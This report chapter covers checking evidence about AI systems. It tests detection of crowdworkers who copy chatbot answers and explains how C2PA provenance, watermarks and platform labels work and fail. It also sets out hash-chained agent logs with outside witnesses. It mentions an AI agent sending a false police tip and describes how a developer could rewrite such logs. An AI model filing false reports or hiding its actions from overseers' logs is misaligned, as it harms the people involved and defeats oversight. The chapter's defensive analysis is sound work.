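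When a question has more than two possible answers, the buyer also has to learn which pairs of answers count as agreement. Answers h and l count if, among questions the model labelled k, workers give them to the same question more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(h, l | k) > P(h | k) × P(l | k).

The method assumes that the questions are broadly alike, that several workers answer each one, and that careful people's answers contain information the model's answers don't. To guarantee that workers can't gain from any form of cheating, it must also assume that a cheater's AI answers reveal almost nothing about the truth or other cheaters' answers beyond what the buyer can learn from its own model's answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this last assumption with five language models and found that it generally fails, even when buyer and cheater use the same model.

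A weaker assumption is enough against workers who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. The assumption is that, after allowing for the buyer's model, careful answers agree with one another more strongly than copied answers agree with careful ones or with each other. It generally held when the buyer and the cheaters used the same model.

The method can fail when workers copy a model unknown to the buyer. Two workers who do this may share habits that the buyer's labels don't account for, and they then earn points for agreeing with each other. Workers who form their own opinion and blend it with an AI's can also outscore honest ones. And because the method measures added information rather than honesty, a careful worker who happens to agree with the buyer's model on everything scores zero.

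In a test on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, labelled by Prolific workers, the method separated the original workers from cheaters with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative and 0.5 for guessing. On a dataset about hateful comments, it barely beat the alternative, 0.85 to 0.84. The cheaters were simulated, and the researchers treated all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been. The language models were also old, such as GPT-4, and newer models may leave people less to add.

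Some original workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a poor reason to withhold a worker's pay. It better justifies reviewing their work more closely or giving their ratings less weight.

### Checking who the worker is

Platforms can also verify people's identities before they start. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie for its Connect panel, and Prolific advertises live identity checks. These checks make it harder for one operator to open hundreds of accounts, which is the main danger with agents, but they do little to stop a verified person from asking a chatbot for every answer.

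They also verify the account holder only once, and accounts can later change hands. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, found people buying and selling MTurk worker numbers on Facebook. When his team invited suspected bots to video interviews, they met real people, often with poor English, who were lying about where they lived.

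Repeating the check during the work would help, but it is more intrusive. Rilla, Werner and colleagues list spoken answers, webcam recordings and supervised video calls as possible measures, and warn that recording raises privacy concerns. Westwood raises the same concern about identity checks, especially in surveys on sensitive topics. A rater who has to judge sexual or extremist material may not want her passport on file with the company that records her answers. The platform can withhold her name from the buyer, but it then holds a database of identities that is valuable to thieves.

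Requiring proof of identity is easier to justify for paid raters, whose thousands of judgements shape a model, than for members of the public who report harm. A tip page that required a passport would have blocked Claude's false tip in Philadelphia, but it would probably have kept out many real witnesses too.

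## Provenance schemes: how they work and what they prove

An evaluator who has confirmed a witness's identity still needs to establish whether the photograph the witness sends is genuine. To do this, the evaluator can look for provenance, a verifiable record of where an item came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main open standard for such records, Content Credentials.

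### Signatures, watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), compares signed provenance with three other tools. Each is used to answer a different question.

| Tool | How it works | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | A device or program attaches a signed record to the file | Who vouches for this file, and has it changed since? |
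| Watermark | A generator hides a signal in the content itself | Did a generator that uses this watermark make or alter this? |
| Fingerprint matching | A service computes a short code from the content and compares it with stored codes | Does this closely resemble an item in the database? |
| After-the-fact detection | A trained model looks for traces of generation | Does this look like AI output? |

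A fingerprint match could have exposed the old footage of Dubai airport that people passed off as an attack on Riyadh, if an earlier copy was in the database. Fingerprints survive resizing and small edits, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

Detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the item, so they are useful against forgers. Microsoft's researchers speculate that their own detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse on difficult images, and attackers can make some detectors miss most fakes.

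Detectors are also poorly suited to showing that an item is genuine. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. Experts concluded that the video was authentic but had trouble supporting that conclusion, because it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a video than to find signs that somebody did. Signed provenance is meant to provide this evidence by creating it when the camera records the image or video.

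### Signing a photograph

Suppose a passer-by uses a phone that supports Content Credentials to photograph a delivery robot next to an injured cyclist. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets out roughly the following steps, and the explainer for version 2.4, released in April 2026, describes the same basic sequence.

1. **Capture.** The phone takes the picture, and its software starts a record called a manifest.
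2. **Assertions.** The software adds statements about the picture, such as which device took it. It lists statements that the signer vouches for separately from those it merely gathered, such as text the user typed.
3. **Hash.** The software runs the file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. This number becomes one of the assertions. The calculation skips the manifest, which is still incomplete, and may skip other parts of the file.
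4. **Signature.** The software lists the hashes of all the assertions in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. If possible, an outside time-stamping authority then confirms that the signature existed at a certain date and time.
5. **Certificate.** The manifest includes a certificate linking the public key to the signer. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates to products it has approved. The phone can store its key and sign without an internet connection.
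6. **Edit.** A newspaper crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program keeps the phone's manifest and adds a new one with its own assertions, signature and hash of the cropped file. It can also record whether each change involved AI.
7. **Validation.** A reader's software checks the newest signature, traces its certificate to the trust list, and checks the assertions against the hashes in the claim. It then computes the file's hash again and compares it with the recorded one.

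The reader cannot repeat the last check on the original photograph because the cropped file lacks some of its pixels. Instead, the newspaper's program checks the phone's manifest when it opens the picture and records the result, so the reader has to trust the editing program as well as the phone. If someone had first cropped the picture in a program that ignores credentials, the next program's signature would implicitly cover that crop too.

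### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential from a trusted signer proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. This assumes that nobody has stolen the key and that the software checks everything it should. The signer is usually a product, such as a phone or an editing program, so naming the photographer requires an extension to the standard.

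The credential does not prove that the scene was real. The passer-by could have paid someone to lie down next to the robot, or photographed a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

A provenance record does not prove that a photograph's caption is true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. Even if the photograph is authentic, it does not show that the missile was Iranian, so reporters had to ask weapons experts.

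Finally, a signature does not prove that the signer is honest or that the signer's equipment received authentic input. *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls this problem "garbage in, gospel out". If an attacker feeds a fake video stream into a device that signs purely in software, the device will sign it like any other video.

Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, one of Adobe's tools still marked the signature as valid, while another tool marked it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification lets software skip the online check for revoked certificates, partly because the check can reveal which item someone is looking at.

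Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses:

- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location of a photograph outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and an approved tool displayed the false one without a warning.
- An attacker can remove a time-stamp and substitute another without detection. An honest time-stamping authority confirms only the current time, so a substitute from one should make an old photograph look newer, which is what someone recycling old footage would want.
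- An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. Most of these faults look fixable. Version 2.3 adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Until those are addressed, an investigator with an important photograph should check separately whether the certificate has been revoked, and ask for the original file. Even with every fault fixed, the standard would not reveal that an accident was staged or that a caption was false.

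### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot that removes a credential. The best-known example is Google's SynthID. For images, it uses one neural network to make faint changes across the picture and another to look for them.

Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key assigns each pixel a value w of +1 or −1 at random, and the generator adds w to its brightness, a change too small to see. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by that pixel's w, and averages the products:

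score = (1/n) Σ (brightness − average) × w

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the score's standard deviation is 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. In a marked picture the score is about 1, which is 20 standard deviations higher. A detector that reports a mark above 0.25 would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million.

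Editing makes the mark harder to detect. If someone keeps only a hundredth of the picture, the score's standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the cut-off has to rise to 2.5 to keep false positives equally rare. The marked fragment still scores about 1, so the detector would almost always miss it. Real systems use patterns that survive editing better, but they face the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

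A text watermark slightly changes how often the generator picks certain words, in a pattern set by a secret key. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat these watermarks and that short passages are hard to check.

Chance false positives can be extremely rare, but an attacker who works out the watermarking scheme can add a watermark to a genuine photograph. A correct detection can also mislead. If someone erases a lamp post from a photograph of a real accident with an AI tool that watermarks its output, the detector will correctly find the watermark, but people may wrongly conclude that the accident was faked.

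Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. The item may come from a camera or from a generator that uses a different watermark or none, or someone may have removed the mark. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Suppose half the items in a channel are fake, one company's generator made 30% of the fakes, and its detector finds 90% of those. An item in which the detector finds no mark still has a 42% chance of being fake.

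### Combining the tools

A watermark can also hold a reference number for a credential stored elsewhere, so that a reader can recover the credential after someone has stripped it from the file. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, the file either had a valid credential attached or had a watermark that led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file.

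*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that re-encoding or recompressing an image breaks an exact hash match even if the picture looks the same. A watermark may then lead an investigator to the right record without proving that her copy is unaltered. If she can obtain the original, she can still compare her copy with it.

Attackers can also turn these tools against genuine evidence. To discredit the passer-by's photograph, the robot's maker could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to it, such as erasing a pebble. The tool would accurately record that AI altered the picture, and a website that displayed only "modified with AI" would help the company dismiss it. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit was and what the picture looked like before.

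In the reverse attack, the attacker takes an AI-generated picture, strips its credential, and signs it with a stolen camera key. If the generator's watermark survives, the picture has a credential that identifies it as a photograph and a watermark that identifies it as AI output. An evaluator will notice this conflict only if she checks for both, but if she finds it, she has good reason to reject the credential, or at least to ask for more evidence.

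### What a missing credential means

In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials. The right answer depends on how much genuine media has them.

Suppose half the items in a channel are fake, and 0.1% of the fakes have a credential they should not have. Let q be the share of genuine items with credentials. Then:

- P(genuine, given a credential) = q / (q + 0.001)
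- P(genuine, given no credential) = (1 − q) / (1 − q + 0.999)

| Genuine items with credentials | Chance that an item with one is genuine | Chance that an item without one is genuine | Genuine items without one, per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.47 | 450 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.33 | 250 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.09 | 50 |

At 10% coverage, an evaluator learns almost nothing from a missing credential, since the chance that the item is genuine falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. At 90% coverage, that chance falls to 0.09. An evaluator who then rejects every item without a credential will usually be right, but she will also reject 50 genuine items out of every 1,000 items she reviews.

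Many of those 50 will come from people who could not sign safely, or could not sign at all, in some cases because their phones are too old. Schellmann and colleagues report that news organisations sometimes deliberately give photographers in hostile places devices that do not support credentials, because a regime could use the records to track the photographers. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own analysis of potential harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

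An evaluator can reduce this unfairness by using the share of genuine items from similar senders that have credentials. Suppose 90% of all genuine photographs have credentials, but only 10% of those from a war zone do. If half of the photographs said to come from the war zone are fake, one without a credential has a 47% chance of being genuine. The share of fakes also matters. In a channel where only 5% of items are fake and 90% of genuine items have credentials, an item without one is still genuine 66% of the time.

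The high figures for items with credentials depend on forgers rarely obtaining valid ones. If 2% of fakes had valid credentials instead of 0.1%, an item with credentials would be genuine 83% of the time at 10% coverage. Stolen keys and cameras that sign AI images could quickly raise the share of fakes with valid credentials, and forgers will have more reason to seek credentials as more people trust them.

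### Signing what an AI system produces

The same methods can make some evidence about AI systems harder to forge. Image generators already attach Content Credentials to their output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Version 2.3 of the specification added a way to embed a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, so a chatbot's answer could carry its developer's signature.

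A signed answer would help a user who complains about it, because the developer could no longer call the text a forgery without claiming that someone had stolen its signing key. Signatures would also have helped readers of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, when a screenshot of a post that did not exist went viral.

But a signature on the answer alone would not show whether a person had told the agent what to write, so the developer would have to sign the prompt as well. To protect the user's privacy, it could add random data to the prompt and sign a hash of the result, so that nobody could find a short prompt by guessing. An investigator who later obtained the prompt and the random data from the user could check them against the signed hash.

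Even if a company signs its model's answers, a missing signature doesn't prove that the model didn't write a paragraph, because anyone can copy an answer without its signature by retyping it or taking a screenshot.

The C2PA specification provides a way to hash a collection of files, and gives the folders of a training data set as an example. An auditor who has the signed record can tell whether someone has since replaced or removed a file. This could be particularly useful for evaluations, because a developer that gives an auditor the hashes of its test questions before running the test can't quietly drop the questions its model fails.

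The record would not show whether the developer trained the model on those files and no others, or where their contents came from. If a rater lets a chatbot choose her answers, the file of ratings gets the same valid signature as a file of her own judgements.

### Why a signed log needs a witness

For an AI agent, overseers need a reliable log of its actions. Developers can make a log tamper-evident by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and the hash before it:

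hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, and entry 500 records that the agent sent a false tip to the police. If someone deletes that entry, every later hash changes, so anyone who kept the original final hash can tell that the log has changed.

But the developer controls both the log and the signing key. It can delete entry 500, recalculate the rest of the chain in well under a second, and sign the new final hash. A regulator who sees only the new version will find a valid signature and a consistent log.

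An independent witness can prevent this. Suppose the developer sends its latest hash every hour to an outside organisation, which stores it. The regulator can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the stored hashes. The developer could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash it sent without being detected. The witness never has to see the log itself, so users' conversations and trade secrets aren't exposed to it.

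The witness also has to confirm that each new hash continues the same log. Otherwise, a developer could keep two versions of the log, register both, and later produce whichever one suited it. C2PA's time-stamping authorities would stamp both versions, because they confirm only that a signature existed at a certain time. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is a closer model because it lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or rewritten earlier entries.

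Even a good witness can't tell whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it, or whether the developer left something out from the start. Young and colleagues consider signing in a data centre more secure than signing on a personal computer, mainly because they expect the administrators to be trustworthy. That is reasonable for checking whether a stranger has forged a photograph, but much less reassuring when the administrators work for the company under investigation.

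Overseers therefore also need records kept by the parties an agent dealt with, such as the websites it visited. The Philadelphia police had their own copy of Claude's false tip, filed as spam, and could have compared it with any log that Anthropic gave them. If a developer has left 1% of its agent's actions out of its log at random, a regulator who collects outside records of 300 actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing from the log.

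A developer with something to hide would choose which actions to omit from its logs, and many actions happen entirely on its own computers. To check those, an overseer would need some of the logging to run on equipment the developer does not control.

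## Provenance and labels in use

A credential helps an evaluator only if it is still attached when the file reaches her. Much of the evidence about how AI systems affect people first appears on social media, so how platforms handle credentials on uploaded files matters a great deal.

### What platforms do with the record

Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to open.

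In October 2025 the online publication Indicator audited five platforms with 516 posts containing AI images and videos, and found correct labels on 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten generators in September and uploaded them to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

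| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |

Instagram's rise is too large to be chance, but the two audits used different generators, and Indicator found that the device used for uploading also mattered. Some labels are also easy to miss. In a larger sample of posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description. Not every platform improved steadily. YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, the news industry's standards body, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

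Two of the 17 files had only a visible watermark, which a platform can't read as easily as metadata. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). Nobody had tried to disguise these files, yet about a third of the time the platforms failed to act on a signal that free tools could read.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools check for. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file.

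The platforms did worse on posts by other people. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand, and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The figure also covers only fakes that the researchers could recognise, and five posts that they could not identify as AI-made had a platform's AI label.

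Suppose half the disputed posts in a channel are deepfakes, and platforms label a third of the deepfakes and none of the genuine posts. An unlabelled post would still have a 40% chance of being a deepfake, so an evaluator should take very little reassurance from a missing label.

### Adoption by AI developers, cameras and newsrooms

AI developers have done the most to add provenance information to content. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. Of the ten generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, six attached credentials that a public tool could verify, and three added Google's SynthID watermark. Meta AI attached only ordinary metadata, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

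Users can also lose credentials by accident. When a writer for The Decoder saved a Sora video with the download button, the credentials survived. Right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

The camera makers Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro signs its photographs. But membership is a poor measure of how many photographs have credentials, as Meta's case shows, and photographs signed in the camera can lose their credentials in the newsroom. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose software for importing pictures stripped the credentials until it persuaded the supplier to fix the problem. Its publishing system still doesn't support credentials, so readers get the pictures without them. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that another newsroom declined to join C2PA because it feared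 that a second mark of trust would weaken its own name.

It is currently easier to identify AI output than to prove that a photograph is genuine. In July 2026 a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely, and detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark. A few days later McConnell's office released an authentic photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was genuine.

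### What people make of a label

An AI label describes an item's origin, but people also treat it as evidence of whether the item is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made participants rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seem to have assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

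If a label lowers belief in true and false items about equally, it lowers c and leaves d′ roughly unchanged. It would make an evaluator more suspicious of all items but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on claims illustrated with pictures. Labels on generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims beside them. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. This would benefit a forger who puts a false caption on an old photograph, as someone did with the footage of Dubai airport. It might also benefit a forger whose generator leaves no mark, since platforms miss so many fakes.

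Labels that warn of harm may work better than labels that say how content was made. In research by Wittenberg and colleagues that LeeYouk also reviews, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that said only that a post was AI-generated hardly changed whether people intended to engage with it. However, someone has to judge that a post is misleading before attaching a harm label, and a platform can't make that judgement from a watermark.

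Labeling a video as fake may not undo its influence, even on people who believe the label. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. An evaluator who has watched a forged video of a robot injuring someone may therefore do better to hand the case to a colleague who hasn't seen it.

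Disclosing AI use also makes honest people less trusted. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A witness who admits to sharpening a dark photograph with AI may be believed less than one who did the same without saying so.

### More detail than "made with AI"

One remedy is to tell viewers what the AI did. LeeYouk's November 2026 study tested a feed in which creators state which AI techniques they used and why, attach the source image, and mark the regions they altered. Viewers can blur those regions, compare the disclosure with an automatic detector's result, and look up the creator's past disclosures.

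Fifteen creators each uploaded three AI-generated or AI-edited images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers each assessed nine posts. Viewers reported that they became more aware of partial edits, and they used the disclosures and histories to decide whom to trust. Viewers who approved of how a creator had disclosed AI use did not consistently trust what the picture showed. Evaluators also need to judge disclosure and content separately, but the study is too small and relies too heavily on self-reports to show that d′ improved.

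LeeYouk describes another study in which detailed disclosures in news articles led readers to check sources more often but trust the articles less, even though readers had said they wanted the detail. A publisher might regret that tradeoff, but it seems worthwhile for an evaluator, whose job includes checking sources.

### Do warnings improve detection?

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning about a set of videos instead of a label on a single video. The researchers divided 1,093 people in Britain into three groups and showed each group five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, while the other two saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. The researchers warned only one of these two groups beforehand that at least one clip was fake.

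Among people who were not warned, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who did not see it. If each set of clips counts as one item, d′ is about −0.03, which means these viewers did not distinguish sets with the deepfake from sets without it.

In the warned group, roughly 40% of those who picked exactly one clip picked the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice among five. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, close to the 0.76 of Tan and colleagues' judges, who also knew that some pictures might be fake. Only 21.6% of the whole warned group picked the deepfake and nothing else, but that figure can't be compared with the 20% because nearly half the group picked more than one clip.

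d′ was zero in the unwarned group and 0.7 in the warned group, but the warning may not explain the difference, because the two groups answered different questions. The unwarned people were asked whether anything seemed odd, not which clip was fake, and might have done just as well if asked that. The warning's drawback is clearer, since 78% of the warned group called at least one genuine clip fake.

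Lewis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a general warning that deepfakes exist made people more likely to disbelieve video clips, whether or not the clips were real. In studies of written news, specific warnings caused less of this indiscriminate disbelief. An organisation that finds forged complaints in one queue would therefore do better to describe those forgeries to the people who read that queue than to remind all its staff that fakes exist.

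### Witnesses in danger

The provenance record that lets an evaluator trace a photograph can also help secret police find the person who took it. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, the human rights organisation WITNESS has warned that poor implementation of C2PA's standard could enable surveillance. Schellmann and colleagues add that publishing a full record could reveal an anonymous source's location or break privacy law in some countries. When newsrooms therefore send photographers out with cameras that lack the standard, their pictures look less trustworthy than the authenticated ones published beside them, even though the photographers took greater risks to get them.

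The standard does not require a name, and an editor can redact a detail such as the location while keeping the rest of the record valid. Both measures help, within limits. A file without a name or location may still contain the phone's model and the time. If 200 people live around the square where soldiers shot someone, and three of them own that model, the police have only three people to question. Redaction also does not help a photographer whose phone the soldiers seize at a checkpoint with the original file on it.

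Redaction also makes the evaluator's job harder, because the time and place are often what she most needs to confirm. A newsroom can partly solve this by checking the original in private, removing the dangerous details and signing the result with its own key. This option is open only to witnesses who have a newsroom's help, and the evaluator must still rely on the newsroom's word, much as she did before the standard existed.

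Another weakness of making identity optional is that leaving out a name will start to look suspicious if most photographers include theirs, just as a missing credential does when nearly all genuine items have one.

Most people who report on AI systems face milder dangers, such as losing their jobs. A warehouse worker who photographs a robot's safety failure could give the signed original to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish its finding without the photo. This protects the worker as long as the regulator can keep the photo secret and her employer can't work out who was there.

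### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It puts one duty on companies that provide generative AI and another on those who use it:

- Providers must put machine-readable marks on generated or altered images, audio, video and text.
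- Users must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave generators already on the market more time to start marking their output. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists their deadline as 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Nobody has to label content published before August.

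The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 that sets out how to comply. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August. The Commission lets signatories rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate.

The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could exempt a large share of social media users. Another law, the Digital Services Act, places a looser obligation on the largest platforms. They must reduce systemic risks, and the Act lists prominent labels as one optional measure.

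California is stricter with platforms. Its AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the governor signed amendments to it on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). One of these, SB 1000, took effect immediately. It extends the Act to providers with fewer than a million monthly users (bill text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026). They must add a hidden disclosure to generated images, video and audio where technically feasible, and offer a free tool for reading it. They no longer have to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

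The rules for platforms start on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large platforms will have to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies an item as AI-generated or camera-made, and let them inspect it. Platforms must not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credentials, so repeating that test in January would be an easy first check on compliance. Makers of cameras and phones have until 1 January 2028, which the California Legislature set in an earlier amendment.

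California also responds to WITNESS's concern. The free tools must not reveal personal information without the person's consent, and a request for consent must warn that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation. Platforms don't have to display personal information. But these rules bind companies, and a hostile government with a copy of the file can still read it with its own software.

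Both laws mainly affect companies that comply. A forger can still look for a generator that doesn't mark its output, so the laws will probably reduce accidental deception sooner than deliberate deception.

### What an evaluator can use today

An evaluator checking a picture or video of an incident should ask the person who recorded it for the original file, because a copy from a platform has probably lost its credentials. She can then run the four free checks that Rijsbosch and colleagues used: a metadata reader, the public tool for verifying Content Credentials, OpenAI's image checker, and Google's SynthID check in its Gemini assistant. If she can get only a platform's copy, the last two checks are the most likely to find something.

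A negative result from the SynthID check means little, since only three of the ten generators in the September test used that watermark.

Judging whether a video looks real and checking it for a watermark are different tasks for a chatbot. In tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Gemini recognised images from Google's own generator in all five cases, even with the visible watermark removed, but did poorly on Sora videos. Grok described one Sora video as authentic footage from "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist.

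Some of these tools report a probability. Reporters told Schellmann and Kshirsagar that a 70% rating is no use to them and that they would prefer a yes or no. Their frustration is understandable, particularly when nobody can explain where the 70% came from. But a tool that turned 70% into "authentic" would only hide the uncertainty. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation can also act on a 70% rating.

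Written evidence has much less protection. The EU's marking duty covers text but California's doesn't, and a retyped complaint carries no mark, so an evaluator still has to check who sent it and whether the events happened.

Developers should be careful about showing AI labels to raters. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one cites a true report whose photograph has an AI label because someone used AI to sharpen it. If 60% of raters prefer the other answer, the reward model learns to deduct 0.41 points for the label, and the trained model learns to avoid citing true reports with labelled photographs. A note that someone had only sharpened the photograph would give raters less reason to mark the answer down.

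## Inoculation: training people to resist manipulation

Most written evidence carries no credential or label, so an evaluator usually has to judge it herself. An organisation could try to train her to do this better. The best-studied training is inoculation, or prebunking, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation, with an explanation, so that they resist it later.

### A vaccine against persuasion

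The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. A vaccine contains a weakened germ that prompts the body to make antibodies. McGuire proposed that people who meet a weak argument against one of their beliefs, and see it answered, will withstand stronger arguments later.

An inoculation has three parts. To prepare raters for invented citations, for instance, a trainer could:

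1. warn them that some AI answers cite sources that don't exist;
2. show them a weakened example, such as an answer that cites a 1962 paper on smartphone addiction;
3. refute it, and explain how a search for the title would expose a less obvious invention.

*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) treats the weakened example as the feature that distinguishes inoculation from similar methods. Debunking corrects a falsehood after people have seen it. An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true but teaches them no new skill. Media-literacy teaching does teach skills, but it can use tips alone, without a weakened example. In practice it overlaps with inoculation, and *Countering Misinformation* classes both as ways to improve people's competence.

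Some inoculations protect a single belief, such as the belief that scientists agree on the cause of climate change. Others teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as emotional language, in the hope that the training will also protect them against claims nobody has anticipated. Such broad protection would suit AI overseers, who can't predict which incidents someone will fake.

### Playing Bad News

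The best-known inoculation against manipulation techniques is the online game Bad News, which people have played more than a million times. The player runs a fake news site and tries to attract as many followers as possible. She chooses among posts and actions, and two meters show her followers and credibility. If her credibility falls to zero, she loses.

The game has six levels, each built around one technique: impersonating people, using emotional language, driving groups apart, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling. The player earns a badge for each technique and finishes in about 15 minutes. The fakes count as weakened examples because they are humorous and have obvious flaws.

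To test the game, researchers usually ask people to rate the reliability of news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Players tend to trust false items less afterwards. They may have become better at telling true from false, which would raise d′, or they may doubt everything more, which would lower c. Telling people to be suspicious could have the second effect without the game.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

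Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19. They used the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, to measure how well participants told true news from fake. They measured how much participants doubted the news on a scale from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false).

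In one group of 96 Bad News players, the AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while doubt rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In a group of 58, the AUC stayed at 0.88 and doubt rose from −0.16 to 0.14.

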